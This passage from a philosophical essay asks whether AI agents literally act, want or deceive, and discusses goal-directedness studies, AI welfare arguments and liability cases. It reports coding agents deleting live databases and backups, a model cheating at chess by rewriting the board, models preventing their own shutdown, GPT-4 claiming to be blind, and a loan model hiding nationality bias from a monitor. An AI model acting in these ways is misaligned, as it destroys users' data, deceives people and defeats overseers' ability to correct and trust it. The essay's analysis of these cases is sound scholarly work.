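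A positive result may not show whose agency the test has detected. Kenton and colleagues consider a person and a robot who share a goal, and admit that their procedure wrongly assigns all the decisions to one agent. The same mistake could occur when a programmer and a coding agent are both trying to get a build to pass. Running the agent while the programmer is away would help to tell the two apart.

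### How goal-directed are language models?

A system can fail at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by first testing each skill the task needs. They then calculate:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result)

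A score of 1 means that the model used its skills fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A model with poor skills can therefore still score 1 if it uses them fully. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random towers average 15 centimetres, the model's skills would allow it to average 17, and its towers average 16.5. Its score is then 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

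Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, running each model 30 times on every task. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimetres tall. Measurements had a typical error of 10 percent, but the models could take as many as they liked. In some tasks the models had to build two towers of nearly equal height, with a 20 percent chance that any action would go wrong and a 20 percent chance that a passage from Wikipedia would interrupt them.

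Most models were not fully goal-directed, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when measuring was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor pair of towers anyway.

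People also cut corners on tasks they have accepted, and we don't conclude that they have no goals, so a sceptic would need more than the models' failure to measure again to show that they had no real goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would compete with careful measurement. Models that scored higher on one task also tended to score higher on the others, and mostly persisted longer in rebuilding a tower that kept falling down.

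Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it did not perform as well as its skills allowed. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in their instructions, so a model with a low score could still have been strongly pursuing something else. They also leave open whether language models are best understood as agents.

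They ran these tests in March and April 2025, and excluded models that reason at length before answering because those often invented the results of their own actions. Coding agents in late 2026 work for hours with real tools, so the scores are a poor guide to them. A later experiment, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), changed an agent's surroundings in controlled ways. The agent coped well when the changes left the task equally difficult, and when it had to do one thing in order to achieve another. Harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its performance. The experiment then used probes to look for information about the goal in the model's internal activity, since an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it.

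### Is agency relative?

All these results depend on choices the researcher makes, such as which goals to consider and what to measure. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four and claim that each depends on a "reference frame", a set of prior choices that they consider arbitrary.

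- An agent needs a boundary, but we can often draw it in several places. A person's stick may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- An agent must be the source of its actions, but whether we find that it is depends on which causes and effects we include in our model.
- An agent must have a goal, but we can find a goal for anything. A rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so we need some principle for ruling out empty goals.
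- An agent must adapt, but we have to decide what counts as adapting. A system that always gives the same output for the same input adapts if any change of output counts, and doesn't if only a change in its rule does.

The two verdicts on the coding agent whose numbers are fixed differed because of the last choice. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later work.

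Even if a coding agent acts only relative to an arbitrary frame, sceptics can't infer that talk of its acting is merely figurative, because relative claims can be literally true. A passenger asleep on a train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not moving relative to her seat. Both statements are literally true, and the first matters to the safety of anyone standing on the track. Similarly, "The agent deleted the check to get a pass" can be literally true relative to a certain choice of boundary, goals and standards of adaptation.

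The comparison with velocity is imperfect, because physicists have exact rules for converting a velocity from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues offer no such rules for agency, and acknowledge that they don't yet know how to choose a frame. They suggest we might prefer frames that help us predict and explain.

They may also exaggerate how arbitrary the choices are. If we redraw the boundary to include the programmer, we are asking about a different system, so a different answer isn't surprising. Other choices are worse than the alternatives. Kenton and colleagues, who also say their results are relative to a frame, explain that if the model omits a system's real goal, the test will wrongly identify a step toward that goal as the goal itself. A programmer who recorded only whether the check was gone, and not whether the build passed, might conclude that the agent wanted to delete checks.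 She could correct this mistake by recording both.

The argument also doesn't separate machines from animals. Someone has to decide where a bee ends and its hive begins, and what counts as a bee adapting to a new field of flowers. If the need for such decisions made talk of action figurative, talk of what bees do would be figurative too, but the sceptics insist that bees really do things.

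## What depends on whether the talk is literal

On its defensible reading, premise 3 implies that once we know which files a coding agent's commands removed and who lost money, nothing important depends on whether the agent literally deleted the files. We can test this by asking who should be held responsible for the loss, whether the agent has interests of its own, and what researchers are claiming when they report that a model deceives people.

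### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada came close to blaming its own AI in the dispute that led to the Canadian Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt took the trip, applied in time and got no refund, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

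Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, interpreted this as suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was simply part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

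Rivers did not have to decide whether the chatbot had literally told Moffatt anything, because Moffatt's claim of negligent misrepresentation did not depend on the chatbot's mind. The claim required that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on this information and lost money.

The airline would also have been liable if the chatbot had had a mind. A comment on Barry Sookman's blog (2024) describes the decision as important because it reaffirms that organisations are generally responsible for what is done on their behalf. The airline would still have owed the money if an employee had given Moffatt the same advice by telephone. The case therefore supports premise 3 on the question of who pays. It was enough for liability that the chatbot's words misled a customer, which is a claim about causal agency.

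### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* identifies the agent as Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A single call to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, removed the database and its backups in nine seconds. According to PC Gamer, the agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. Railway helped resolve the problem. In a similar incident in July 2025, an agent made by Replit wiped a live database during a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025).

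After the deletion at PocketOS, the agent was asked for an explanation and listed the safety rules it had violated. The company's founder, Jer Crane, called this a confession in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). But he dismissed "AI deleted some data, oops" as the surface story and concentrated on systemic failures at two of his suppliers. According to Tom's Hardware, he meant Cursor running Claude, and Railway's infrastructure. Describing the agent in such human terms did not stop Crane from blaming companies.

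He had good reason to, because the agent had access to a command that erased both the live data and the backups. A tired engineer who issued it by mistake would have done just as much damage.

However, the right precautions do depend on whether the agent was pursuing a goal. Someone who leaves a ladder in a garden should make sure it won't fall over, but someone who keeps a dog there needs a fence, because a dog that wants to get out will look for a gap. If the dog bites a neighbour, the owner can't excuse herself by saying that the dog did it, since she needed the fence because dogs do things.

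Similarly, if a coding agent deletes databases only in response to one particular error, its developers can correct that response. If it will try any available means of finishing its task, they also have to limit what it can access, because they can't list every means in advance. So minimal agency makes a practical difference, and it increases the responsibility of the people who deploy the system.

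### Agency washing

In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) worry that talk of AI agents will help companies avoid blame. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people grant one another, not a property an individual has. It involves being accountable, which means that you have rights and duties, and that others can praise or blame you and ask for your reasons. They examined six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s. All six required an agent to control its behaviour and organise it to achieve something, but only one included any element of accountability.

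By their standard, present-day systems are agents only for people who treat them as accountable. They propose asking users whether they would blame an AI agent for a failure, whether they consider it answerable, and whether they would give it a gift and expect one back. They think talk of AI agency goes beyond the facts to the extent that these questions sound absurd.

Timaite and Castelle also warn that granting AI agents legal personhood would enable "agency washing", in which corporations avoid liability for what their products do. A person with a claim against the product might then recover nothing, since a program has no money of its own. They cite legal scholars who think that existing rules on vicarious liability can still deal with such cases. Under these rules, one party is liable for another's wrongs, as employers often are for those of their employees.

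As an account of what agency is, this excludes bees, which have no duties and can't give reasons. Yet the sceptics are surely right that bees do things. The account also seems to include some volcanoes, because villagers who blame their mountain for an eruption are holding it accountable. Timaite and Castelle could reply that they are describing a social status, which a volcano may have in one village but not in another. But then a coding agent could lack that status and still pursue goals, so their argument doesn't show that the agent has only causal agency.

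Their warning doesn't depend on their theory. A company benefits if its customers blame the software, and Air Canada tried an argument of this sort. The tactic relies on inferring "The company is not to blame" from "The AI did it", and that inference is invalid whether or not "The AI did it" is literal.

Blaming the system itself would require showing much more than that it caused the harm. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, distinguishes causal from moral responsibility and takes three conditions for moral responsibility from Christian List and Philip Pettit. The agent must face a choice between doing something good and something bad, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them.

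The agent at PocketOS may have had some control if it could have stopped and asked for help. Its confession is poor evidence that it could judge what it was doing. Timaite and Castelle point out that it is unclear how a model's later explanations relate to its earlier output. Dai adds that holding someone responsible involves a penalty or some other response meant to shape what they do in future. The obvious way to shape what a language model does in future is to improve it, which is a job for its developers.

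Even an AI system that met all three conditions would not relieve its makers of blame, because blaming one party need not reduce the blame on another. Suppose a haulage firm sets a timetable that drivers can keep only by speeding, and one of them speeds and injures a cyclist. Both the driver and the firm are to blame.

### From desires to wellbeing

Whether an AI system has interests of its own depends much more directly on whether the talk is literal. In *AI Wellbeing*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that things can go well or badly for some existing language model agents. Their argument from desires runs roughly as follows:

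1. Some language model agents have desires.
2. A being's life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied.
3. If a being's life can go well or badly, we have to take its wellbeing into account.

Conclusion: we have to take the wellbeing of some language model agents into account.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend premise 1 using the simulated town in which one character organised a Valentine's Day party. The characters keep their goals and observations in a file as English sentences, and these sentences affect what the characters do next. According to Jerry Fodor, beliefs and desires are states that have meaning, cause behaviour and largely fit our everyday generalisations about what people think and want. The sentences seem to meet these conditions, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the characters think in English.

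Premise 2 comes from the desire-satisfaction theory of wellbeing. Its main rivals hold that a life goes well if it contains pleasure, or if it contains goods such as knowledge and achievement. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think AI systems might do well by these standards too. For instance, Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, adds the skills it learns to a growing library, which could count as achievement. They consider their conclusion probable enough, though not proved, that we should not lower an AI system's wellbeing without some benefit to make up for it.

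If "The agent wants a passing build" is only figurative, premise 1 is false and the argument fails. A guide may say that lava wants to reach the sea, but nobody wrongs the lava by building a wall in its way. "The agent deleted the check" is literally true, but that wouldn't be enough for the argument, because causing a deletion doesn't give a system anything to gain or lose. Chalmers's quasi-desires wouldn't be enough either. The agent may literally have them, but premise 2 is about desires, and we would need a further reason to think that satisfying a quasi-desire benefits anyone.

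Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the same distinction to corporations. They concede that it is a "useful fiction" to say that Microsoft has beliefs and desires, but they hold that it would really have them only if we could explain its behaviour without mentioning what somebody else thought about that behaviour. When Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer files the papers because of their beliefs about Microsoft's actions. The company is therefore like a marionette, whose movements we explain by the puppeteer's thoughts about them.

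Someone who thinks it doesn't matter whether such talk is literal can't dismiss Microsoft's welfare in this way. But the coding agent passes the test that Microsoft fails, because nobody else planned the deletion of the check.

Even a literal desire may not be the kind that matters for wellbeing. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off, though he gets nothing out of it. It is hard to believe that turning on each radio makes his life better. Chris Heathwood therefore distinguishes being disposed to bring something about from finding it appealing, and holds that only the second contributes to wellbeing.

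Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it reached the action by reasoning toward its basic goals rather than from habit or compulsion. By that standard, a coding agent could be attracted to deleting a check as a way to get a passing build. But Quinn could also reason carefully about how to reach a radio on a high shelf. We would still have to ask whether the passing build appeals to the agent, because minimal agency doesn't guarantee that it does. Charles Taylor, whom Dai quotes, thought it crucial to agents that "things matter to them".

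*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, makes a more cautious argument about robust agency, which involves pursuing goals through states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. It argues only that there is a realistic possibility both that robust agency is enough to make a being deserve moral consideration and that some AI systems will have it in the near future. It concludes that companies should start assessing their systems and preparing for this possibility.

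If talk of AI systems' beliefs and desires is figurative, the claim about future systems loses its support. But doubt about whether the talk is literal does not defeat an argument that relies on a realistic possibility. To defeat it, the sceptic has to be confident that the systems will have no such states, and the comparison with volcanoes doesn't justify that confidence.

### Is consciousness needed as well?

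Many people would say that a being's desires matter only if it is phenomenally conscious, meaning that it has experiences such as pain or the taste of coffee. *AI Wellbeing* calls this the Consciousness Requirement. If the requirement is correct, an AI agent could literally want a passing build and fail to get one without anything bad happening to it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the requirement. They point out that someone whose desires came true during a deep sleep might wake up and say that their life had improved in the meantime. A defender of the requirement can answer that sleepers can have wellbeing because they are capable of being conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a being might have this capacity and never use it. It would then have wellbeing without ever having had an experience, which the requirement was supposed to rule out.

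Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also imagine a being that behaves exactly like a person and has the same goals and achievements, but has no experiences. Suppose we give it one unchanging experience of a plain white field. It seems absurd that its life could now go well or badly when it couldn't before. This shows that not just any experience is enough for wellbeing, but those who think wellbeing requires experience can accept that and hold that a desire contributes to wellbeing only if its owner can feel something about how it turns out. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a similar proposal ad hoc, since most theories of desire don't mention feeling. But a theory of desire is meant to explain what wanting is, and may leave out part of what makes it good to get what one wants.

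They add that AI agents may be conscious after all. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when it is broadcast to many mental systems. They think the memory files of the characters in the simulated town may already work this way. A sceptic about AI welfare can therefore dispute either that AI agents have desires or that they are conscious, but only the first dispute is about whether talk of AI agents wanting things is literal.

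### What "The model deceived us" asserts

AI safety researchers use "scheming" to mean covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people intended. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares reports of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which thrilled her trainers. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

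Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in AI research. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and claimed to be blind. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In an experiment on cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74 percent of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was hacking, but the experimenters also counted unexpected moves as hacks, even though such moves may just be bad chess.

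They ask researchers to be careful with words such as "pretend" and "deceive". They argue that to deceive someone, a system must give false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. They don't deny that AI systems could scheme, and they allow that words for states of mind are sometimes reasonable.

The statement "The model deceived its user" can make weaker or stronger claims. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adapts a scale that biologists use for animals:

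| What the speaker may be claiming | Animal or human example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model caused a false belief. | A stick insect looks like a twig. | The user believed something false because of the output. |
| Something triggered a misleading response. | An opossum plays dead. | The response stays the same whatever the user believes. |
| The model misled the user because of what the user would then believe. | A poker player bluffs. | The model changes its approach when the user grows suspicious. |

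The claim in the first row requires only causal agency, so it can be literally true of a stick insect. The claim in the last row implies that the model has a goal and some grasp of what the user thinks, which is what researchers mean by strategic deception. Sceptics who call all three claims figurative miss the difference between them, as do journalists who treat evidence for the first as evidence for the last.

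Researchers who study scheming can reply that they couldn't describe strategic deception without words for states of mind, because deceiving someone in this way means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself. Summerfield and colleagues object that models play roles, and that an actor who plays a gangster doesn't have a gangster's desires. The researchers can answer, like Shanahan and colleagues, that the words apply to the character. They can add that users mostly deal with one character, the default assistant. This seems right, but it doesn't justify a claim about the default assistant if the experiment put the model in a different role.

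Summerfield and colleagues suggest a way to test how much words like "resisted" add. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to let itself be shut down, and the model sometimes prevents the shutdown. Researchers could instead tell a model to recommend one dessert and let it learn that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent in that case, "It resisted being shut down" may describe only a response to conflicting instructions.

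That would be reassuring about the model's motives, but a model that disables its off switch because of conflicting instructions still keeps running. We can often predict harm without knowing which description is correct. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. The model may have planned to hide the bias, or it may have acquired a habit of using harsher words for them. Either way, a bank that used the model would deny loans to the same applicants.

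The two possibilities call for different safeguards. If the harsh language is a habit, the bank can test the model on matched applications that differ only in nationality, retrain it, and test it again. If the model is hiding its bias strategically and can tell when it is being tested, it may pass the second test and then write harsh summaries again when real customers apply.
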